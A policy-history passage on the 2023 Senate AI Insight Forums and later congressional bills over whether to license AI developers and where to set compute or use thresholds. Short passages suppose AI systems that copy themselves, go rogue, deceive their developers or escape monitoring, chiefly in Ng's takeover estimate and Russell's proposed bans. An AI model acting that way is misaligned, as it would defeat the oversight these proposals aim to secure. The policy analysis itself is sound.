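The hosts published the names of the guests and some opening and closing remarks. Participants could talk to reporters afterwards and submit written statements of up to five pages, according to Bourgon (2023), *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. The senators' report links to statements from the last eight forums but none from the first, where the best-known executives spoke. Nobody published a transcript. By contrast, the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of its September 12 hearing, held the day before the forums began, contains the witnesses' prepared statements and their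 written answers to senators' follow-up questions.

### Every hand goes up

At the opening forum, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. He then told reporters that some people had mentioned licensing and testing but that "no consensus emerged yet," Roll Call reported in *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says*. Opinions differed on proposals including Blumenthal and Hawley's. Some participants wanted Congress to create a new agency, and others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no general power to punish companies.

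Schumer did not name the people who suggested licensing. His guests included Altman and Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had both publicly asked for licenses, and the chief executive of IBM, which had doubted the need for a new agency. Anyone following the Judiciary hearings probably already knew about the split he described. The show of hands also revealed little, because a person who wants more research grants and a person who wants a license for every large model can both agree that government has a role.

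Musk told reporters that the purpose had not been "jumping into the deep end and making rules." He expected a group to study the matter first, then propose rules and hear industry's objections.

Guests at the October innovation forum argued over how much regulation was reasonable. They included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had just published a manifesto against slowing technology down, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who had helped write an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, saw tension in the room but did not think it was insurmountable. She thought the important part would be when senators started "putting pen to paper."

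Around the time of that forum, the four hosts filed their own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (S. 3050). It would set up a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and require reports on data sharing, financial regulation and military uses of AI. The bill had no licensing requirement and did not come out of the forums, which had hardly begun.

In November the participants mostly discussed tools other than licensing. Several people at the forum on high-impact uses wanted systems for those uses tested for civil rights and safety problems before deployment. At the liability forum, Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, called liability a critical tool for dealing with present and future risks (*AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, asked for an expert regulator of digital platforms. Miller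 also lists risk tiers among the topics. At the elections forum, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that a law requiring labels on AI-generated content might apply to a political advertisement only because software had written its captions. A licensing law would also have to define what it covers, and too broad a definition would cost a company far more than a label.

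### December 6: the case for a license

The eighth forum brought together believers in catastrophic risk and their critics for two hours. Schumer began by asking each participant to give, in thirty seconds or less, a "p(doom)," the probability that artificial general intelligence ends in disaster, and a "p(hope)." Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave a figure in double digits. Stuart Russell rejected the question, arguing that people will decide what happens with AI, so it can't be forecast like the weather. He later told Miller that the participants who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Nobody published the answers, so this claim rests on his recollection.

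The written statements are better evidence of what people proposed. In his *Written statement* (2023), Bourgon asked for a new federal office that would monitor AI risks and have the power to license "cutting edge or frontier AI development," with requirements that would change as the technology did. MIRI believes that building smarter-than-human AI with present methods would most likely end in human extinction, so an office of this kind would have to act during development. A check before release would come too late if the danger arises while the system is still in the developer's laboratory.

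Bourgon expected such an office to take time to set up. In the meantime, he proposed, companies should have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. Congress could empower the institute to halt development in a national security emergency. Bourgon also noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 requires developers to report the results of safety tests but does not clearly require them to run any. If testing is optional, companies have a reason to avoid it, and any law that relied on reporting alone would have the same weakness.

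He also wanted a registry of advanced AI chips that recorded each chip's location, owner, use and cluster size. He considered computing power the best means of enforcement, because developers cannot build the strongest systems without expensive hardware that is hard to get. But he did not propose a computing threshold for requiring a license or define "frontier."

In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) proposed what amounts to a license, though he did not use that word for his main proposal. A developer of a potentially catastrophic system would need government authorization before full training and again before deployment, and would get it only by showing with scientific evidence that the system is safe enough. He compared this burden of proof to a drug company's. He preferred it to an arrangement in which officials have to find the problem themselves, because it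 would give companies a reason to pay for safety research. In July he had spoken of licensing people and organizations, but by December he was asking for approval of individual systems.

Bengio was also the participant who came closest to proposing a compute threshold. He suggested that regulators use training compute as a proxy for danger, as in Biden's order, and argued that they could treat low-compute systems more lightly with reasonable confidence. Like Altman, he expected the threshold to move as training became more efficient, and he thought it should also reflect progress in understanding safety. He gave no number himself but referred the senators to a threshold in an appendix of the *Frontier AI Regulation* paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

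He wanted a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model could become open-source. Researchers had removed Llama 2's safety protections for a few hundred dollars. Releasing a strong model would also weaken controls on compute, since a person who starts from it needs much less computation to make a dangerous one.

The *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) proposed requiring developers to prove to regulators that their systems are safe before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. Russell admitted that "safe" is too vague for a rule and proposed starting with behavior that is plainly unacceptable. Systems would be barred from copying themselves, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information relevant to national security or defaming real people. As in his July proposal, any system that broke these rules would come off the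 market. Copies of open-source systems would have to register themselves and contain code that lets a regulator switch them off.

Russell's approach needs no compute threshold because it would apply to systems of any size. Read strictly, however, his rule against defamation would have taken the chatbots of 2023 off the market, since by his own account language models were already defaming real people. Developers would also have struggled to comply, because nobody knew how to prove that a large language model would never produce a particular kind of sentence.

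### The case against

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed licensing in his *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023). He argued that calls for "industry restraint and AI licensing" would lead to rules that large incumbents exploit at the expense of startups. He defended open-source AI as a check on those companies, a tool for academics who cannot afford to train large models, and a source of security, because many people can look for flaws in it. He also warned that heavy regulation would hand leadership to China.

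Altman and Smith had wanted to spare small developers, but Casado did not discuss a threshold that would do so. His objection is strong against a low threshold, or one that a regulator could later lower. It is weaker against a high threshold but still applies, because a startup that wants to compete with the leaders must eventually cross it. Casado's own firm invests in such startups.

Casado wrongly claimed that the AI industry had "now solved" the problem that nobody can explain how AI models reach their conclusions. In statements for the same forum, Russell called the internals of such models largely impossible to understand, and Bourgon wrote that people have no real understanding of how they work. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, which does research on this problem, called it "a very difficult problem" but was optimistic about it. Casado's error matters for licensing because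 an agency that could read a model's reasoning would have a much easier time deciding whether to approve the model.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who leads AI Fund, opposed both licensing and a compute threshold. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023) compares AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can power a drone or a laboratory that makes a bioweapon. Governments therefore regulate weapons and medical devices, not motors. Likewise, small and large models can both give bad medical advice. Ng wrote that companies that would rather not compete with open-source software encourage fear of AI to get licensing rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them.

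Ng wanted Congress to regulate applications, in tiers based on how risky the use is and how many people it reaches. A chat service with 100 million users would have heavier duties than a research project with 100. Basing duties on the number of users makes good sense for misinformation, where harm grows with the audience, but works badly for biological weapons, since one capable user is enough to cause the harm.

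The motor analogy has a similar limit. A motor does nothing until someone builds it into a machine, but a general-purpose chatbot will answer questions on almost any subject as soon as it is released. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) describes tests by his company, Gryphon Scientific, which evaluates AI models for biological risks. His staff asked leading models several dozen questions about making and using a biological weapon, repeating each at least ten times because the answers vary. The models often made mistakes but answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, though nobody had built them into a biological application. One of his scientists, who had worked with a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged that they could solve common laboratory problems at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. Ng replied that the laboratory work remains hard whatever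 a chatbot suggests, and Casagrande agreed that it was still unclear how much the models would help an attacker.

Ng also tried to estimate the risk that most worried Bourgon. He split an AI takeover into steps and guessed a probability for each over the next 100 years:

- a leading system goes rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000
- other AI systems fail to detect and stop it: less than 1 in 100
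- it gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100

Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10 million, or one extinction in about a billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical, and it depends entirely on his guesses. The second and third steps may also be much more likely once the first has happened, since an AI able to deceive its developers might deceive other monitors too. Bourgon's estimate at the forum was about a million times higher. Anyone who accepts Ng's figure has no reason to accept the burden of a license to guard against this danger.

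### Statements that asked for neither

Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company must meet stricter safety standards as its models become more dangerous, and must pause training if it cannot. He offered the policy as a prototype for later regulation but did not ask for licensing or a compute threshold. He also reported that researchers had found larger systems to be consistently more capable, which supports Bengio's use of compute as a proxy against Ng's objection, and that the computation used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach a fixed threshold set a hundred times above the largest existing run in two years.

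Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, likewise wrote about his company's own rules. His *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) described tests for dangerous persuasion, hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous behavior, with thresholds that would change how OpenAI secures and releases a model. It did not mention a licensing agency, which Altman had asked for seven months earlier. Mądry's job was internal safety, so the omission may not mean that OpenAI had changed its mind, but neither laboratory asked the senators for licensing in these statements.

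Two participants wanted better evidence before Congress chose a rule. Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, argued that nobody could assess the biological risk of AI without comparing AI with what an attacker could already find on the internet. To his knowledge, no one had done so. Casagrande reported that the research organization RAND had made this comparison with his company's help. Teams with a language model planned the operational side of a biological attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but not the scientific side. Casagrande called the result preliminary because there were few teams. Titus also wanted different rules for chatbots and for specialized tools that design proteins or genes. A compute threshold set for large language models would miss many of these tools, which usually take far less computation to train.

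Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared fears of AI catastrophe to the fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), she proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life that would define artificial general intelligence, watch for it and plan what to do if it appeared. Companies could take part voluntarily.

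| Statement | Government permission first? | Systems it should apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgon | Yes, a license for development | "Frontier" AI, undefined |
| Bengio | Yes, authorization before full training and deployment | Potentially catastrophic systems, with compute as a proxy but no figure |
| Russell | Yes, proof of safety before release | Systems of any size, judged by behavior |
| Casado | Opposed | No test proposed |
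| Ng | Opposed | Applications, by risk and reach; opposed compute as a test |
| Kaplan | Did not ask for it | Company policy, by potential for catastrophe |
| Mądry | Did not ask for it | Company policy, by measured risk |
| Titus | Did not ask for it | Separate rules for chatbots and biological tools |
| Casagrande | Took no position | Took no position |
| Omaar | Did not ask for it | Voluntary monitoring for general intelligence |

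Three of these ten people wanted some form of government permission, two opposed it, and none specified a number of operations in writing. The only prominent threshold at the time was the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's executive order.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) ended the forum with four points he thought everyone could agree on: AI can do great good and great harm; open-source competition might help safety if leading developers became more open; government must enforce guardrails; and research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) needs federal support. He did not mention licenses or a test for which systems the guardrails would cover.

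The hosts then handed the work to the Senate committees, and Rounds told reporters it was time for the committees to say what interested them. In late November Schumer had promised legislation in "months, not days, not years," and called a comprehensive bipartisan law "exceedingly ambitious," according to Fortune (2023).

### What reached the roadmap

On May 15, 2024, the four senators published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which they called a roadmap. They confined it to areas of consensus that they thought deserved bipartisan consideration. The roadmap does not use the word "license" for AI developers, propose a new AI agency, or mention Blumenthal and Hawley's framework. In their summary of the doomsday forum, the senators wrote that participants differed widely in how worried they were and mostly agreed on the need for more research, but they left out the requests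 for licenses and authorizations.

The Senate AI Working Group's clearest commitment was to spending. It wanted Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible. That figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had chaired. Schmidt suggested it at the opening forum, and the senators reported that everyone at the innovation forum supported the commission's funding levels.

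On risk, the senators acknowledged that participants had proposed several triggers, including the amount of computation, the number of parameters and the type of use. They asked committees to consider rules based on what systems can do, with regular updates. Until tests could measure capabilities directly, committees might look for "proxy metrics". This is close to Altman's answer to Ossoff in May 2023 and to Bengio's case for a compute threshold. The senators did not list capabilities or set a number for any proxy.

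The senators used even softer language on testing, encouraging companies to test their systems and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards." They left it to the committees to develop an analytical framework for deciding when, if ever, government should require a test before release. Their recommendations fell well short of licensing because they gave no official the power to refuse a release.

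The strongest controls in the roadmap are in its section on national security. The senators asked committees to work out when powerful AI systems should face export controls, and when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. They pointed to the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data, the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons. A company could hardly sell a classified model to the public, so classification could restrict a developer more severely than most licenses. The senators did not say how powerful such a system would have to be.

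The senators also left definitions to the committees, which they said should agree on "shared clear definitions for all key terms" and work with experts to define artificial general intelligence, since there was no wide agreement on what it means. They named several existing bills that they supported in whole or in part. These covered research computing, workforce data, small business loans and other subjects, but none would license AI developers.

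The Future of Life Institute (2024), the nonprofit that Tegmark leads, replied in June with much of what the senators had left out. It wanted to require developers to prove that an advanced general-purpose system is suitable for release, and to give independent auditors the authority to block one that poses a serious unresolved risk. It also proposed several thresholds for coverage, including training compute, and meeting any one of them would bring a system under scrutiny. That would catch an efficient model that stays below the compute threshold but is dangerous by another measure. It would also cover more developers, as Casado and Ng had feared.

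### What the hosts could learn in private

The forums were educational. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" from the first one but said afterward that she had learned a lot. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, which supports open-source software, was surprised to find little division over open models at the liability forum. Some company representatives and advocates may find it easier to concede a point without the audience they have to impress at a public hearing.

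But a concession is of limited use to a drafter if nobody records it. Participants told Miller that people at the doomsday forum quickly dismissed the argument that calls for regulation were an attempt to keep out competitors. Casado and Ng had both made that argument in writing. Without a transcript, a committee could not tell whether someone had answered them well or they had been outnumbered. By contrast, anyone drafting a bill can read what Montgomery conceded under Graham's questioning in May.

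The hosts also never gave the participants competing texts to compare. They could have circulated two short definitions, one covering every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the other covering a list of high-risk uses, and asked each person which one they could accept and what they would change. This would have required Ng to say whether he could accept any high threshold and Bengio to choose a number. Blumenthal and Hawley's witnesses had no bill text to react to either, so the problem was not unique to closed meetings. A committee markup forces such choices, but no senator had to vote on anything at the forums.

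Publishing only areas of consensus worked against licensing. Everyone could support more research money, while a license imposes costs on identifiable companies, whose representatives were at the forums. Such a proposal will rarely win unanimous support from the people it would regulate, however good the arguments for it. Committees that wanted to pursue licensing after May 2024 had to begin by deciding which systems the law should cover, a question Ossoff had put to Altman a year earlier.

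## Choosing a trigger: what the bills introduced in Congress covered

By May 2024, when the Senate AI Working Group left definitions to the committees, members of both chambers had already filed bills that needed them. A statute can't rely on an example such as GPT-4, so the sponsors had to choose a trigger, and they variously chose how people use a system, how large the company is, or how much computation went into the model.

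| Proposal | Date | What it would cover | Main duty | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Buck–Eshoo, H.R. 4223 | June 2023 | No systems; a commission would advise | None for companies | Sent to a House committee |
| Warren–Graham, S. 2597 | July 2023 | Platforms with enough US users and sales | License to operate | Sent to a Senate committee |
| Thune–Klobuchar, S. 3312 | November 2023 | Systems used for listed kinds of decision | Self-certification | Approved by committee, no floor vote |
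| Beyer–Eshoo, H.R. 6881 | December 2023 | Large models with many users or outputs | Disclosure | Sent to a House committee |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework | April 2024 | Models above 10²⁶ operations that are general-purpose or built for a dangerous field | License before release | Principles only |
| S. 5616 | December 2024 | The largest models | Review before release | Sent to a Senate committee |

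### A commission before a definition

Representatives Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo, both California Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, introduced the National AI Commission Act in June 2023, five weeks after Altman's testimony. Their bill would have set up a commission of 20 members, half chosen by each party, to review how the country regulates AI and recommend new rules or agencies. The commission would have delivered an interim report after six months and a final one six months later. The bill does not define a covered system because it would have placed no duties on companies.

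Leaving the threshold to a commission had some merit in June 2023, when Altman had just failed to give Ossoff a firm one. A commission with a deadline would also have had to put its answer in writing, which the Insight Forums never required of anyone. The drawback was delay. At the tenfold yearly growth in compute that Kaplan reported, a threshold that was suitable at the commission's first meeting could have been badly out of date by its last. In hindsight the delay looks minor. If Congress had passed the bill that summer, the final report would have been ready at about the time a Senate committee first voted on any of the other bills. The House sent the bill to its science committee, which never voted on it.

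### A license for the largest companies

Of the bills filed in 2023, Warren and Graham's Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act came closest to what Altman had asked for, at least in name. It would create an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms inside a new federal commission. Lenhart (2023) called it the first outline of such an agency in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*.

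"Platform" covers digital services that let users post or interact with content, services that help people buy and sell, and any service that allows "searches or queries that access or display a large volume of information." Lenhart expected the last category to cover generative AI tools. That is probably right, though a chatbot company could argue that its product composes answers rather than displaying stored information.

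A platform needs a license only if it is "dominant," which depends on its monthly active users in the United States and its net annual sales. Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* calls this a "size-based" approach. In a summary, Senator Lindsey Graham's office described the intended targets as companies "like Facebook, Google, and Amazon."

Every year the platform's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would have to jointly certify that it complied with the rest of the law. Most of the law's dozens of rules are about competition, privacy and content moderation. For example, Google could not make its cloud customers buy other services before they could use its language models, and it might have to give up its cloud business because it competes there with its own customers.

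Under Warren and Graham's bill, the license belongs to the company, so Google would not need a new one for each model. Blumenthal and Hawley left this point open. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Warren and Graham's bill does not require developers to test models before release. The two senators were trying to control the conduct of very large companies, some of which also built AI.

For that purpose, size is a good trigger. Companies already track their sales and users, so an agency could check those figures without any theory of what makes a model dangerous. A size trigger also spares startups, which Casado and Ng said a licensing law would crush. Lenhart noted that critics of licensing by risk usually complain that it keeps new companies out of the market, and that Warren and Graham avoided this by licensing only dominant firms.

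A company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do. Under a trigger based on company size, a laboratory with few customers and little revenue would need no license, even if it had trained the most dangerous model in the country. The developer of an open-weight model can't count the people who run their own copies as monthly users. Meta would have needed a license in 2023 because of Facebook and Instagram, regardless of Llama 2. An online shop with enough customers would also need one.

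The bill's privacy rules apply to companies of any size, so even a small chatbot company would have had to avoid designing its service in a way likely to cause physical, economic or psychological injury, among other harms. Lenhart found the text unclear on whether this duty applied to nonprofits, which are common among open-source developers.

Revoking a license would be harder than proving that a company needs one. The office would have to show that the company had engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that harmed people, and had done nothing to correct it. A single disastrous release might not qualify, even if it was reckless.

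Lenhart was uneasy about the lack of classification by risk but had not decided whether to support licensing. Lenhart argued that online services touch so many parts of life that judging their risks takes expertise from across the federal government. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023), lists no later action.

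### Rules for particular uses

Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, took nearly the opposite approach in the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which they introduced on November 15, 2023, with two more senators from each party. Thune put the full text into the Congressional Record, under *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023).

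The sponsors considered licensing and rejected it. According to MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High Impact AI*, they argued that letting companies certify themselves would create fewer bottlenecks in the federal government and leave more room for innovation. Their argument is a practical answer to Senator Hirono's doubts about the size of a licensing scheme.

The bill covers two classes of system, both defined by their use. A "high-impact" system is one "specifically developed with the intended purpose of making decisions" that affect a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. Its deployer, the organization that uses or operates it, would send the Commerce Department a report on the system's design and safety plans before deployment and every year after that.

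A "critical-impact" system is one "used or intended to be used" for decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect" in any of three areas:

- the collection of biometric data, such as face scans, without people's consent
- the direct management and operation of critical infrastructure, including infrastructure in space
- criminal justice

Systems used only by the Defense Department or an intelligence agency are exempt from both classes.

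Both definitions also require that the use pose a "significant risk" to constitutional rights or to safety, which the bill defines as a combination of "severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration risk of harm." Read literally, this requires all four qualities. Software that controls the gates of a dam might fail once in a thousand years and flood a town, but that risk is not high-probability. Software that often caused brief power cuts would pose a probable risk but not a long-lasting one. The Commerce Department would have to prove that a system met this test after its deployer had already decided that it was not covered.

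The duties are lighter than they first appear. A deployer of a critical-impact system would have to finish a risk assessment at least 30 days before making the system public, but would then have 90 days to report on it to the Department of Commerce. The report could therefore arrive two months after the release. The Secretary "may not prohibit" a release based on a review of the report, however alarming, and could ban a deployment only if the organization had intentionally broken the law.

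The department would also write standards for testing and evaluation, and deployers would certify that their systems met them. It would first have to prepare a plan within a year of enactment, and a new standard would normally take effect at least 180 days after it was issued. Deployers would have nothing to certify until the first standard took effect. NHTSA regulates cars the same way, but it has developed crash standards over decades.

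Placing the duties on deployers corrects a flaw in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, under which a developer might have to register because of how a stranger used its model. If an electric utility used GPT-4 to help run its grid, the utility would have to do the assessment. OpenAI would have to give the utility documentation on matters such as training data, model size and known limitations, but only if it had agreed to supply the model. The bill illustrates Montgomery's case for "precision regulation," since the utility knows much better than OpenAI what happens if the software makes a mistake.

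The criminal justice part has a strange gap, however, because the duties for critical-impact systems apply only to a "non-government organization." A police department that ran facial recognition software itself would not be covered, though a contractor that ran the same software for the department would be.

The larger omission is general-purpose AI. Under this trigger, the developer of a very capable model has no duties until someone puts the model to a listed use, and then most of the duties fall on the user. Helping someone make a pathogen is not a listed use, and a terrorist would ignore the requirement to file a risk assessment. The trigger also does not address the danger that worried Bourgon, which arises while a model is still in the laboratory.

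### What the Future of Life Institute wanted changed

Six months after the bill appeared, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) called it the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but insufficient against catastrophic risks. The institute thought fairly small amendments could fix this.

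Several of the institute's proposals concerned the trigger. It wanted to add "reasonably expected" uses, because intent is hard to prove and a general-purpose system may have no single intended use. It also proposed deleting the significant-risk condition from the definitions. The assessment is meant to determine how risky a system is, so a company should not be able to avoid it by asserting beforehand that the risk is low. Where the phrase remained, the institute wanted "and" changed to "or," since major AI risks tend to be severe but improbable.

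The institute also wanted the bill to cover developers and to treat any general-purpose system more capable than GPT-4 as critical-impact, whatever its use. This would close the bill's biggest gap, but it would bring back the Blumenthal–Hawley framework's problem of measuring other models against GPT-4. The bill's sponsors had avoided that problem by regulating uses.

On enforcement, the institute objected most strongly to self-certification, which it compared to companies "grading their own homework." It wanted independent assessors and pointed out that the country does not rely on self-certification for airplanes. The comparison is imperfect, since the Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, but the agency issues the certificate and can withhold it. The institute also wanted the Secretary to be able to block a system if its assessment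 revealed an unacceptable risk. That power would have made the bill close to a licensing law for the listed uses.

Its criticism of the penalties was also sound. The maximum fine was the greater of $300,000 and twice the value of the transaction behind the violation. Many violations, such as a missing report, involve no transaction, and $300,000 was about 0.00014 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue. Companies would also get a chance to fix most violations before being fined, which gave them little reason to comply until the department noticed a violation. Because nobody would have to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information, the department might not be able to tell whether an assessment was complete.

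Staffing needs partly justify the sponsors' design. A regulator that had to approve every AI system used in hiring, lending, policing and power supply would need a very large staff, while one that writes standards and pursues violators could start with a small one. This argument is weakest for infrastructure, where a single failure can be a disaster that a fine can't undo.

### What the committee changed

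The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill on July 31, 2024. *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2024) summarizes it and quotes Thune's hope that Schumer would bring it to the floor "as soon as possible." The committee's text, which Congress printed in December, shows that members had worked on the definitions.

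The new definition of "significant risk" largely follows what the Future of Life Institute had asked for. It means a risk of "high-impact, severe, high-intensity, or long-duration harm," or a high probability of substantial harm. The dam software would count. But the new wording sets no minimum probability for severe harm, so nearly any software that helps run a power station might count as well. The old definition excluded too much, and this one gives deployers little basis for saying their systems are safe enough to fall outside the law.

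For rights, by contrast, the committee narrowed the trigger. The bill had covered uses that posed a significant risk to constitutional rights, but the committee's version covered only uses that violated them. A company would have to conclude that its own system broke the Constitution before the rights trigger applied to it. Since the Constitution mostly restrains governments, and the bill's critical-impact duties fall only on nongovernmental organizations, this trigger would have covered very little.

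The other changes to the definitions were mixed:

- Critical-impact systems now include those that "facilitate" a human decision, so a company could not escape by having an employee approve the software's recommendations.
- A list of sectors, among them transportation, energy, communications and water, replaced the general reference to critical infrastructure, and the mention of space disappeared.
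- Anyone who substantially modifies a system or trains it on new data now counts as a deployer. This deals with fine-tuning, which the 2023 framework had ignored, though only for the listed uses.

The committee narrowed a separate duty to tell users about AI-generated content. The original bill applied it to almost any public website or app above a modest size. The committee's version covers only platforms that mainly provide a forum for users' own content, which seems to leave out a chatbot's own website.

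The committee gave the department power to investigate and added developers to the clause on when the department must act. The clause that sets the fines still names only deployers. The committee kept self-certification, the $300,000 figure and the ban on blocking a release because of its risk assessment. The bill still has no trigger for general-purpose models or for compute.

This bill got further than any other proposal in the table. BillSponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023* records that the committee reported it on December 18, 2024, and that it went on the Senate calendar, the list of bills ready for the full chamber. Congress ended 16 days later without voting on it. When the committee voted, just before the August recess of an election year, Mondaq's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* judged passage unlikely.

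### Numbers in the definition

Representatives Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023. A foundation model is a general model that others can adapt to many tasks, and the bill describes one as generally having at least a billion parameters. Its duties would apply to providers whose model produces more than 100,000 outputs a month or has more than 30,000 monthly users. The Federal Trade Commission would write rules on what those providers must disclose, including information about training data. The threshold could be low because the bill would not require a license. Even the smallest Llama 2 model has seven billion parameters, well above the bill's figure. An agency could count parameters easily, but it would struggle to count the outputs of an open-weight model running on other people's computers. The House sent the bill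 to committee, and it went no further.

A licensing law needs a much higher threshold to spare most developers. Four senators proposed one in April 2024: Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. They sent their framework to the leaders of the Senate AI Working Group, who were about to publish their roadmap. The Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* calls it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks, and lists these as biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

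The framework would have covered models that were trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and were either general-purpose or intended for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators called the computing threshold, which matched the one in Biden's executive order, an initial figure. They said the framework was limited to models "still yet to be developed," so unlike Blumenthal and Hawley's, it would not have applied to GPT-4.

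Companies that sell or rent large amounts of AI computing power would have to vet their customers and report big purchases. A developer would have to notify the government before starting a training run above the threshold, and build in safeguards against the four dangers. Before release, the developer would need a license, and reviewers would consider only whether those safeguards were sufficient. The license would also determine how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model could be released with open weights, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers.

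Compute suits the decision about who must notify the government, because a developer can estimate it in advance and an agency can check it against records of chips and running time. Once there is a model to test, reviewers look for the four dangers. Because the list is closed, the agency could not refuse a license because it disliked a chatbot's politics or feared job losses. The Center for AI Policy's model legislation, released a week earlier, also used compute but sorted systems into several tiers.

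Because developers would need a license in advance, the agency would not have to prove that a model had hurt anyone. The hard part would be deciding whether safeguards were good enough against a biological attack that had never happened, using tests that Amodei had described as being in their infancy. Given RAND's mixed results on biological attacks, two reviewers could easily interpret the same evidence differently.

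The trigger misses every harm that doesn't need a huge model. It would not cover facial recognition, biased lending software or most deepfakes, which were the focus of Thune and Klobuchar's bill and much of Hawley's half of the 2023 framework. It would also leave out most biological design tools, because the framework covers a specialized model only if it passes 10²⁶. Loss of control, the main concern of Bourgon and Russell, is not one of the four dangers either, so a model that might deceive its developers could get a license as long as it would not help anyone build a weapon.

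On December 19, 2024, the four senators turned their framework into S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined them. The bill still focused on the largest models and the same four dangers, and it assigned the review before release to a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It went to committee too late for a hearing and lapsed when the Congress ended fifteen days later, the same day Romney retired from the Senate.

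## Writing a numerical definition: the Center for AI Policy's draft bills

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published its first licensing bill in August 2023, two months before President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. CAIP chose its own numbers, whereas the four senators who proposed the same threshold in April 2024 could take it from the order. Critics attacked CAIP's numbers within days of the bill's publication, and CAIP rewrote the definition twice over the next twenty months.

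| Version | Test for coverage | Who would need a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Act, August 2023 | Any one of several lines, including 70% on MMLU and, at first, a trillion training tokens | Developers of any covered model |
| Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, April 2024 | Four tiers, with the first duties at 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers of systems in the upper tiers |
| Responsible AI Act of 2025, April 2025 | The largest general-purpose systems, with an exemption for developers who spend under $1 billion on training | Covered developers, before deployment |

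### Several lines joined by "or"

When CAIP launched, its first chief executive, Larsen, wrote that the group wanted to give the US government a "stop button for AI." Larsen expected that governments would have to hold back unsafe AI development for several years to prevent a catastrophe. CAIP therefore proposed a federal authority that would monitor hardware and issue licenses, and that could shut down advanced projects in a clear emergency. The authority could stop only work it had legal power over, so CAIP wanted the definition to include every model that might turn out to be dangerous, even if it also included many harmless ones.

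The draft counted a model as "frontier AI" if it crossed any one of several thresholds. Critics quoted two of them exactly: a score of 70% on MMLU and training on more than one trillion tokens. Another was the number of parameters, apparently 80 billion, since one critic complained that many academic models above that size were much weaker than Llama 2. Another was based on the cost or computing power of training, but its exact value is uncertain.

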